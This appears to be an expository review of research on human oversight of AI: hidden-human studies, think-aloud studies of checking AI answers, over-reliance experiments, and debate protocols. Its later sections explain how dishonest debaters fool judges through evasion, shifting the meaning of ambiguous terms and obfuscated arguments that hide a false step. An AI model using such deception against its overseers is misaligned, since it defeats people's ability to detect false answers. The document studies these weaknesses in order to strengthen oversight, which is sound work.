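Participants in a hidden-human study respond both to the hidden human's abilities and to their own belief that they are dealing with an AI. If they accept many of the assistant's errors, the study alone cannot show which of the two is the cause.

Researchers can use a sham-AI group to measure the effect of belief alone only when participants can't see whether they are getting help. This works for software that is said to adjust the difficulty of a puzzle, because people cannot easily tell whether it is doing so. It doesn't work for diagnostic advice, because a radiologist can see whether a diagnosis has appeared on her screen. Studies of advice instead need a comparison group that receives the same advice and knows it comes from a person. Most hidden-human studies leave this group out.

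Suppose participants accept 60% of planted errors when they think the assistant is an AI, and 50% when they know a person is typing. The belief that they are dealing with an AI then accounts for ten percentage points. They would accept the other 50% even from a person, but without the second group, researchers would have attributed the full 60% to automation bias. The comparison works only if the wizard does not know which participants have been told about her, since she might otherwise write more warmly or carefully for them.

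Participants who know they are dealing with a human may be reluctant to contradict that person, or may assume that the person is tired or underpaid. The ten-point difference therefore measures the effect of believing they are dealing with an AI rather than with that particular human. The Dundee dictation experiment made such a comparison in 1990, and its participants, like the patients three decades later, gave higher ratings when they knew that a human was involved.

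The evidence so far suggests that deceiving participants about the source of advice matters more in studies of trust than in studies of reliance. AI labels repeatedly changed ratings, but the one experiment here that compared labels and also counted how often participants accepted wrong advice found no significant difference in those errors. If that result holds up, many studies of oversight could tell participants that a human is standing in for the AI without losing much.

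This finding may not hold for an assistant that people believe to be better than any expert. Gaube and colleagues described CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson as equally good, so their experiment isolates the effect of the AI label. A researcher simulating a far more capable system would also want participants to believe it is superior, which would change their beliefs about both what the adviser is and how good it is. To separate the two effects, the researcher would need four groups, with the adviser described as either an AI or a human and as either an ordinary or an outstanding expert.

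## Thinking aloud while checking an AI's work

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. The results do not show whether a radiologist who accepted one had looked behind the heart and missed the disease or had never looked there. One way to find out is a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking during a task (a concurrent report) or just after it (a retrospective report), and researchers analyse the recordings. These can reveal which evidence a person considered before accepting a machine's answer, but talking may change how carefully people check.

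### What people can report

The usual justification for the method comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which proposed that people can report what is in short-term memory, the few items they are attending to at a given moment. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head will probably think of 315, the product of 7 and 45, on the way to 765, and she can say it aloud as she thinks of it. She cannot report how she adds 3 and 4, because she remembers the answer without any steps in between. Similarly, as people get used to a longer task, they stop attending to the intermediate steps, so they work faster and have less to report.

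Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbal report. At the first, people voice thoughts already in words, which should not affect their thinking. At the second, they put something like an image into words, which may slow them down but should not much change the course of their thinking. At the third, they explain themselves or report on something they would not otherwise have attended to, which can change how they think. An overseer who murmurs "November, returned, five items" as she reads a result is at the first level. If the experimenter asks why she believes the figure, she moves to the third, and may realize as she looks for a reason that she doesn't have one.

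They supported this with experiments that compared talking with silence. In one, by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished pairs of letters, and another 20 worked silently. The talkers solved about as many problems but took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons had a different effect. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and told some of them to state a reason for every move. Those people found shorter solutions and then did better on a harder version. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so having to find a reason seems to help, whether or not people say it aloud.

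*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. All kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

This is reassuring about puzzles, which nobody can solve without thinking. But an overseer can accept an AI's answer without thinking about it. If the experimenter then reminds her to keep talking, she has to say something, and the evidence she was about to skip may be the easiest thing to talk about.

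Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had raised the more basic objection in 1977 that people often do not know what caused their behaviour. In a variety of settings, participants who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. An overseer might say she accepted an answer because it fitted what she knew, when its confident tone had persuaded her. Ericsson and Simon replied that such participants had never attended to the real causes and so had to guess. On their account, an overseer's remark "I'm looking at the November rows" is good evidence of what she was doing, but her explanation "I trusted it because the method was sound" is an inference that may be wrong.

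Retrospective reports cannot alter decisions already made, but people forget and confuse similar cases. Ericsson and Simon therefore preferred to ask about one particular episode, soon after a short task. They also warned against suggesting the answer. A participant who did not open a source can easily say yes when a researcher asks whether she checked it. A participant who mentions unprompted that the link led to figures for the wrong year almost certainly opened it.

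### An assistant that could hear its users

*Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992), by David Maulsby, Saul Greenberg and Richard Mander, combined a hidden human with users who talked about their work. The agent, Turvy, was a researcher behind a screen. According to a chapter in *Watch What I Do*, users taught it through demonstrations and verbal hints. A slide titled *Wizard of Oz experiment method* outlines a similar procedure, in which the user does a task once while thinking aloud about goals and methods, and the agent secretly builds a description of the actions. In a study of oversight, it matters who is listening and whether talking changes how users work. Such changes did not matter with Turvy, because talking was part of how users taught it.

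Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, gave 13 experienced analysts about 75 minutes to investigate whether footballers with darker skin receive more red cards. The analysts wrote code in an on-screen notebook, with suggestions in a panel beside it. They believed an AI was producing the suggestions, but a wizard in another room watched their screens and either chose from 32 prepared suggestions or wrote new ones with ChatGPT, sometimes correcting its output. Some suggestions supplied code for a step the analyst had already chosen, but most were about planning the analysis, such as taking a player's age into account or using a different statistical model.

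The 13 analysts saw about 12 suggestions each. Of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have built into their work, they used 47 (52%). Twelve said that the assistant had raised ideas they had not considered. The analysts often ignored suggestions that arrived while they were busy with something else, and nine said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another moment.

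The 52% is an adoption rate and does not show over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors, and they did not assess the finished analyses because a question like this one has several defensible answers. The analysts' comments are better evidence of how they checked the assistant's work. One went through the code for a suggestion line by line because she did not trust it. Another found a suggestion very convincing but said she lacked the statistical knowledge to judge it. She also said that the assistant had turned her into a "clicking machine". This describes poor oversight, but it is a general judgement about herself, of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, and it does not identify any suggestion that she accepted without thinking.

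The wizard could also hear the analysts, whom the researchers had encouraged to think aloud or write notes. When the assistant suggested using age, one analyst remarked that it "somehow knew that I was going to do this". If he had mentioned age aloud, the wizard would have heard him, whereas an assistant that reads only the notebook would not. Gu and colleagues describe a wizard who worked from the notebook, but it is hard to ignore what one has just heard. A wizard who overhears participants' plans can make the simulated assistant seem better at anticipating them than a real one would be, and participants may then be more willing to trust it. Researchers could avoid this by not letting the wizard hear the participants.

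### How analysts check a finished analysis

The same research group also studied how people check analyses written by a real AI. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues recruited 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company. They asked participants to imagine that an intern had asked an AI a question and was unsure whether the answer was correct. The answers came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs its own code. Participants could read its explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original data and the tables from each intermediate step.

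The researchers chose answers with subtle mistakes that the AI had made by itself. One question was how many items bought in November were returned. The AI counted every unit, although the analyst wanted the number of different products. In another task, it left out the brand "Nivea Men" when listing the best-rated Nivea products.

To turn the recordings into data, two researchers first looked for recurring themes and drafted a set of labels for what participants were doing. Both labelled a few recordings independently, met to resolve unclear cases and broadened some of the labels. They then labelled all 52 attempts to check an analysis, 39 of which involved an error. For example, one participant's work on a question about flights became a sequence of six steps:

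1. reads only the AI's explanation
2. notices a problem
3. follows the AI's procedure, using the data as support
4. notices a second problem, in the code
5. looks only at the final table
6. confirms that there is an error

In 41 of the 52 attempts, participants began by working through what the AI had done. On 31 occasions, participants had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, and on 17 of these they turned mainly to the data. Checking the data is a sensible way to follow up a suspicion, but people may never become suspicious if the AI's explanation has no obvious fault. In the November task, one participant used the AI's explanation and code, which reflected the AI's misunderstanding, to work out what the answer should look like, and then accepted the answer because it matched.

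Over-reliance can't be calculated from the labels, because the final one covers both deciding that there was an error and deciding that there was none. The set-up also encouraged vigilance, since checking was the participants' only job and the practice task contained an error to put them on guard. The researchers asked them to explain why they used each part of the display and regularly prompted those who fell silent, which Ericsson and Simon would expect to change how they thought. The study is therefore a good guide to how people check when they are trying to, but not to how often they would bother.

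### From 16 people to 308

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used thinking aloud to find hypotheses and then tested them in an experiment. First, 16 people each answered three questions on a video call with ChatGPT's help. They ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 correct first answers (3% under-reliance) and 9 of its 13 wrong ones (69% over-reliance), although 13 wrong answers are too few for a precise estimate of over-reliance. Participants were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

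In the recordings, whether people relied on an answer seemed to depend on the explanation that came with it, contradictions in that explanation, and links to sources. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, but the participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking sources.

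For the experiment, the researchers recruited 308 people online and gave them answers from an invented language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with real AI systems. Each person answered eight questions, and Theta was wrong on four of them. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
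|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

The over-reliance figures are high partly because the questions were difficult. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered each question correctly without help, so participants would have made many of these mistakes anyway. The differences between the rows are more useful. Sources reduced both kinds of mistake, while explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

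One person in the think-aloud study said that more explanation would make it easier to rely on an answer. The experiment supports this, so people can sometimes identify what influences them, despite Nisbett and Wilson's objection. But participants also considered explanations important for judging whether an answer was reliable, and they were too optimistic about that. Researchers could learn from the interviews and recordings that explanations were persuasive, but they needed an experiment with known errors to find out whether explanations helped people judge answers.

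The evidence on contradictions is weaker. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that implied a share of about half. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the questions they belonged to may have been easier for other reasons.

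### What talking does to checking

When sources were available, people in the think-aloud study opened at least one of them 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Kim and colleagues give this as an example of how thinking aloud may change behaviour. But talking may not account for all of the difference, because the think-aloud participants were also on a call with a researcher. Many had also asked ChatGPT for the sources themselves, sometimes at the researchers' suggestion, and people are more likely to open sources they have asked for.

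Even so, this much extra checking may not necessarily make a study understate over-reliance by much. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, online participants accepted it 63% of the time if they opened a source and 76% if they did not, or about 73% overall. If they had opened sources 63.8% of the time and those two acceptance rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 68%. Two and a half times as much checking would have lowered over-reliance by only about five percentage points. The effect would be much larger in a task where a check nearly always exposes the error.

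The experimenter's presence can also affect performance. In a Tower of Hanoi experiment by Davis and others, which Ericsson and Simon describe, people did better on the practice problem when the experimenter was there, whether or not they had to give reasons. Overseers who know that a researcher is listening may likewise take more care than they would alone.

Talking could have the opposite effect when an overseer is already busy. Describing the gauges would have given the students working a joystick in Skitka's flight simulator another task. It might have made them look at the gauges more often or respond more slowly. The direction of the bias probably depends on whether the overseer lacks motivation or attention.

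Routine acceptance may leave nothing to transcribe. Suppose an assistant has been right 50 times in a row and the overseer silently approves its next answer in two seconds. She may have recognised at a glance that it was correct, or she may not have read it. If the theory is right, she could not report much in either case, because she has stopped attending to the steps. The same can happen when a developer approves a coding agent's next command. A researcher who asks an overseer what she is thinking interrupts the habit that the study is meant to observe.

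### Recording what people do not say

Researchers could directly measure the effect of thinking aloud by including a silent control group. They would randomly assign people to think aloud or work silently, give both groups the same planted errors, and compare how many they accepted and how often they checked. None of the studies of analysts and ChatGPT users did this. It would also take far more people than think-aloud studies usually have. Each group would need to judge about 385 wrong answers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance from 60% to 50%. With six planted errors per person, that means at least 64 people in each group, and more if some people are consistently more careful than others. Researchers would need to transcribe only a few people's recordings, since the comparison depends on counting decisions.

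Researchers can also let people work in silence, then replay a recording of their screen and stop at particular decisions to ask what they remember thinking. This doesn't affect the original decisions, and it gives people more information than the Volvo drivers had when they explained their crashes in interviews. But a recording can also help people invent a plausible account, much as the pilots in the cockpit experiment remembered cues that had never appeared. Researchers should at least ask these questions before revealing which answers were wrong, since someone who has just learned of a mistake may defend it.

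Researchers can then check what people say against logs and eye-tracking. If a log shows that someone accepted an answer after two seconds without opening the source, she did not check the answer there, even if she remembers doing so. Eye-tracking can show whether she looked at a figure that contradicted the answer, but not what she made of it, just as the Volvo drivers' gaze did not show that they were waiting for the car to steer. If she looked at the figure for several seconds before accepting the answer, the researcher should stop the recording at that point and ask what she was thinking.

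## Physics experts standing in for superhuman debaters

The analysts and ChatGPT users could check an answer by opening a source or rereading the code. Checking helps only if the overseer can recognise a mistake. If an AI system knows far more physics than she does, she may read its whole explanation and still not know whether it is right. Debate is one proposal for supervising such systems. Developers would train two AI systems to win arguments before a human judge, hoping that the truth is easier to defend than a lie because a liar's opponent can point the judge to the mistake.

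Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observed that whether debate works depends on people as well as machines. A judge who can follow arguments she could not have thought of may reach better answers than she would alone, but a judge with strong prejudices may reward whichever debater appeals to those prejudices. Training would then produce AI systems good at exploiting prejudice. The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters. They called this a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique in which the use of human stand-ins is not secret.

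### Choosing a question

The experimenters must know the right answer to score the judge's verdict. The wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win even if the judge is poor. The debaters must know more than the judge, but she needs some facts that she can check. If only the debaters have seen how a coin landed, for example, their arguments can't help her. The full case for the right answer should also be too long for the debate, so that the debaters have to find the point on which they disagree.

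Irving and Askell also wanted to avoid "tells", signs of lying such as tone of voice or a pause to make something up, which an AI system might not show. They had built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player won most of the informal games. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because describing a real picture is much easier than inventing one quickly.

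Experimenters can remove many tells by showing judges only a finished transcript, but debaters then can't correct a judge's misunderstanding. In an early debate between computer scientists, a layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't know what she was thinking, so never corrected her. In the next debate, about quantum computers, a judge asked questions throughout, and several other people then read the transcript. All of them identified the honest debater. Two debates prove very little, but the first shows that an honest expert can lose even if the liar does nothing clever.

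### Poor liars and useful failures

Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make debate look safe when it was not. People may lie badly because they dislike it or lack practice, and scientists are usually experts only in trying to tell the truth. An honest debater who beats a poor liar might still lose to a good one. Experiments with AI debaters may have the same problem. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes a later project that ended chiefly because the models of the time could not argue competently enough for wrong answers. Even with skilled human liars, the results might not hold for AI debaters far more capable than any person.

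Irving and Askell replied that comparisons may transfer better than absolute scores. A finding that one debate format beats another is more likely to hold for future AI than a finding that judges are right 90% of the time. This is plausible if the better format helps the judge follow the argument, but less so if it exploits a human weakness. The 15-second test would probably do very well in a trial with people, but it would be useless against an AI system that can invent details instantly. Researchers therefore need to know why a format won before they assume it will also work better with future AI.

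They also argued that it would be useful to see a debate format fail. If a human liar can beat a format, a more capable AI liar probably can too, and developers who learn this early have time to try something else. But a format can also fail because the honest human was not good enough. An AI debater might have found a flaw that she missed, or explained one more clearly than she did.

### From free text to structured rounds

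A team at OpenAI began running debates between physics experts in the second half of 2019. The debates in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book whose problems need careful thought but little calculation. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. One expert defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while another defended a clearly worse answer.

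At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and compare their accuracy with that of people who read only one explanation or nothing. But the workers rushed, and the team then tried very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges were unreliable.

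The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. A small but statistically significant improvement would not have been enough, because an AI system trained to win will learn to use whichever lies still work. The team ran debates, found out how the dishonest debater was winning, changed the rules and tried again. Elizabeth Barnes, one of the main researchers, later told the podcaster Daniel Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this process.

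The first problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them or replying with questions of their own. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and then changed the subject. Judges also lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides tended to repeat their most persuasive points.

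In response, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and this continues until the judge has only a narrow question to decide. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with a liar who says there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. She supports this by claiming there are five primes up to 10, while the honest debater says there are four. The next round is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which the judge can settle by counting, without checking anything else.

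The new format exposed a problem with ambiguity. "Between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If it does not, the only prime is 7. The argument fails on either reading, but the liar can avoid being caught by including 5 when her opponent attacks the count and excluding it when her opponent attacks the addition.

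In one of the physics debates, the ambiguous phrase was "the iceberg". The dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. The dishonest debater could therefore use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the first step and the ice and air together when defending the second. The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain this to someone who already found the physics confusing.

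### Questioning a copy of a debater

To address ambiguity, the team used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument came under attack later, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning.

The honest debater might ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, she can point out that the total displacement has not increased, so the water need not overflow. If the copy includes the air, she can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy changes its answer when she repeats the question, she can quote the contradiction. This exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes, so the questioning uses little of her ten minutes.

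Cross-examination also makes a large difference in theory. In the formal model of debate, the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in NEXP, which contains PSPACE and also covers problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

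Developers can save a copy of a language model during a debate and question it later, but they can't do this with a person. After three more rounds, a human debater knows why her opponent is asking about a term she used earlier, and she can't forget what she has learned. One substitute is for the debaters to act in good faith. If an answer surprises the opponent, they return to the point where the term first appeared, agree on its meaning and replay the debate from there. This requires the dishonest debater to cooperate when lying well matters most to the experiment.

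The other substitute uses teams of two. In the first version, which the researchers had not yet tried when they published the rules, both debaters' partners are out of the room when the debate begins. If a debater suspects that her opponent has changed the meaning of a term, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner then reads everything and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger wins the debate.

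A reader of the write-up pointed out that this rule would tempt any losing team, because a blind guess succeeds half the time. A liar with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise her chance of winning to 50% by making a challenge. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a simpler version, in which a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers cross-examination questions for the debater. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

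Two honest physicists on the same team may describe the same iceberg differently, so a contradiction between them is weaker evidence of lying than a contradiction between two copies of the same model. Cross-examination could therefore work better with AI debaters than with people.

The team also wanted more skilled dishonest debaters. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to debate against trained honest debaters. The team chose judges with a short test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly, which selected for attentive people, and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which preserved the capability gap.

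### A flaw that neither debater can find

All these rules depend on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. Barnes found a case where the honest debater didn't know, when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, the water would travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the distances would differ. She believed this argument was wrong but could not say where.

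Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The liar presents a long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps are false. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps and exactly one is false. If the honest debater knows which one, she can lead the judge to it in seven rounds by halving the argument each round. If she does not know, she can do no better than pick steps at random, and a judge who checks five steps will find the flaw only 5% of the time.

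In the other 95% of cases, the judge sees five sound steps, just as she would if the whole argument were sound. If she was 50% confident in the argument beforehand, seeing them should raise her confidence only to about 51%. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 90 steps, which is nearly the whole argument, so the debate would save her little work.

The judge cannot simply reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too, and a liar can always claim that a long honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes are easier to judge. If a conclusion fails only when at least ten of the 100 steps are false, then whenever it fails, checking 20 steps at random has at least a 90% chance of finding a false one.

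Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it has factors, but there is no known efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the factors are so hard to find. They are more worried about physics arguments that look ordinary.

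They also explain how to make such arguments. The liar picks a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true, then argues both that it is true and that her conclusion follows from it. Since the conclusion is false, one part of this argument must be false, but she does not know which. She can then split each part in the same way. In a version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, exactly one part is false however many times she splits them, so seven rounds would hide one false statement among 128.

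As far as the team could tell, arguments of this kind could be made for every physics question they had studied, but the evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. A straightforward test would be to give the arguments to independent physicists and count how many find the false step.

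The physics debates exposed a weakness in debate, but the way the honest debaters argued may also have been partly at fault. Barnes wrote in 2025 that they might have done better with arguments built from independent lines of evidence, which do not collapse when one step fails. If so, a more capable AI debater might avoid that weakness in their arguments.

### Rewarding a debater for well-placed doubt

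*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) proposes rules under which the second debater does not have to find the flaw in the first debater's argument. The first debater, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and the second, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part, and a human judge decides whether the last part is true. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if she named the right direction, and loses that many if she did not.

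Take the argument with one false step in 100 again, and suppose that the debate lasts a single round. The estimator is sure that the conclusion is false but has no idea which step is to blame, so he gives every step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. If she cannot locate the flaw either, her average gain is

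0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying that 99% is too high also gains her nothing on average, so she cannot benefit from a flaw that she has hidden even from herself.

An estimator can use the same figures against an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps are true, the estimator can give each one a 99% chance of being true and insist that the conclusion is false. The prover then gains only 0.01 points by proving the estimator wrong about any single step. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot cause a large error about the conclusion. Formally, if the chance of error on each part is at most *ε*, the chance of error on the conclusion must be at most *ρε*, where a low *ρ* means a stable argument.

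An argument with 100 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, in a case where two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is only 4. To keep out false arguments, the protocol also rejects correct ones that are not stable enough.

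A revision in July 2026 corrected a definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that it is still unknown whether most important questions have stable arguments. In a reply to them, Barnes praised the mathematics but said she did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of the protocol using language models, with no human debaters or judges. They trained small models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text, and used stronger models to judge the final claims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate between larger models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported, and the estimator rated everything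 about 50% likely. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way the models learn. But models that cannot split a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of the protocol, and the experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws.

People might provide a better test. *Cognitive Science*, a call for research from the UK AI Security Institute, asks researchers to run prover-estimator debates with human participants, and notes that the protocol "has not been empirically tested". It also asks them to replicate the earlier finding that cross-examination helps. Later human experiments, including the student debates at New York University, did not use cross-examination.

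Irving, who was then at the institute, thought experiments since the OpenAI work had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and very high reliability as the measure of success. She preferred this to testing for a significant improvement over a baseline, because that requires so many debates that each has to be cheap and shallow. It is also harder for a liar to hide a flaw in a short, simple debate.

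In the proof, the estimator finds safe probabilities by repeatedly playing the prover against herself, which requires access to a copy of her, as cross-examination does. A human estimator would have no such copy and would have to rely on judgement, which is a serious handicap. An experiment could still measure how good that judgement is by using ten-step physics arguments, half of them with a planted error, and paying both players according to the protocol's scoring rule. The flawed arguments would show whether an estimator who cannot find the error can still stop the prover from profiting, and the sound ones would show how often the same caution makes an honest prover lose.

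## Student debaters, and the AI debaters that followed

The OpenAI team used its physics debates to find flaws in the rules. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters to measure how much debate helps a judge compared with questioning a single expert. From the results, they predicted that as debaters become more skilled, judges of debates will make fewer mistakes, while judges who hear only one expert will make more. Researchers have since repeated the comparison with much better AI debaters, so this is one of the few studies with human stand-ins whose forecast can be checked.

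### Debates about a hidden story

The 19 participants all worked at New York University during the study. Twelve were undergraduates from its debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They took turns as debaters and judges, so the judges of the human debates knew that the debaters were people standing in for AI.

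The debates were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on long texts. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Each debate set the right answer against a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, and because it was fiction, the judge's general knowledge was little help.

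Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. In each round, each could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented lines as quotations, though they could still misrepresent the story. The judge saw neither speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which was one of the "tells" that had worried Irving and Askell.

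In the consultancy sessions, the judge questioned one expert, the consultant, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so judges in both formats had the same amount to read. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful even when its answers are false.

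### When another round is worth it

After each round, the judge stated how likely she thought each answer was and decided whether to continue. Her score was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Without the penalty for continuing, she could have kept going until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

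A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who says she is 95% sure scores −0.07 if she is right and −4.32 if she is wrong. Because confident mistakes lose so many points, a judge gets the best average score by reporting her actual confidence.

Suppose she is 80% sure, and that she is right in 80% of such cases. If she stops now, her expected score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.72

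At 90%, the same calculation gives −0.47. Moving from 80% to 90% therefore adds about 0.25 points, five times the penalty, so another round is worthwhile.

She cannot be certain that the round will raise her confidence to 90%, because then she should already be 90% confident. Suppose instead that the round has a three in four chance of raising her confidence to 90% and a one in four chance of lowering it to 50%. Her expected score before the penalty is then −0.60. This is a gain of only 0.12, but it is still more than twice the penalty.

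Judges nevertheless tended to stop too soon. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or right after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to correct them. The researchers suggest that the time and effort of another round may also have discouraged judges from continuing, an effect they had not allowed for when they set the penalty.

### How often the judges were right

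| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Debates between people also took fewer rounds than consultancies with people, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0. The average score was −0.89 in those debates and −1.24 in human consultancy. Judges in human consultancy were right 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

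Debate helped judges reject wrong answers more than the ten-point difference in accuracy suggests. Judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant was dishonest, but chose it only 16% of the time in debates. Their average accuracy with consultants was higher than 60% because they were usually right when the consultant was honest. If half the consultants were honest, judges rejected about 12% of right answers.

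The consultancy average therefore depends on how often consultants have to lie. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. If 90% of the human consultants had been honest and judges had treated them the same way, accuracy would have been about 85%, much the same as in debate. But judges who knew most consultants were honest would probably have checked them less and accepted more of the remaining lies.

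The evidence for even the ten-point difference is fairly weak. The test gave *p* = 0.04, and with this many sessions the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The sessions also weren't independent, because the same few people judged many of them and the researchers sometimes reused a question. The two best judges, both researchers on the project, judged all 36 of their human debates correctly. Without them, debate accuracy would have been about 80%, although they may have raised the consultancy figure too.

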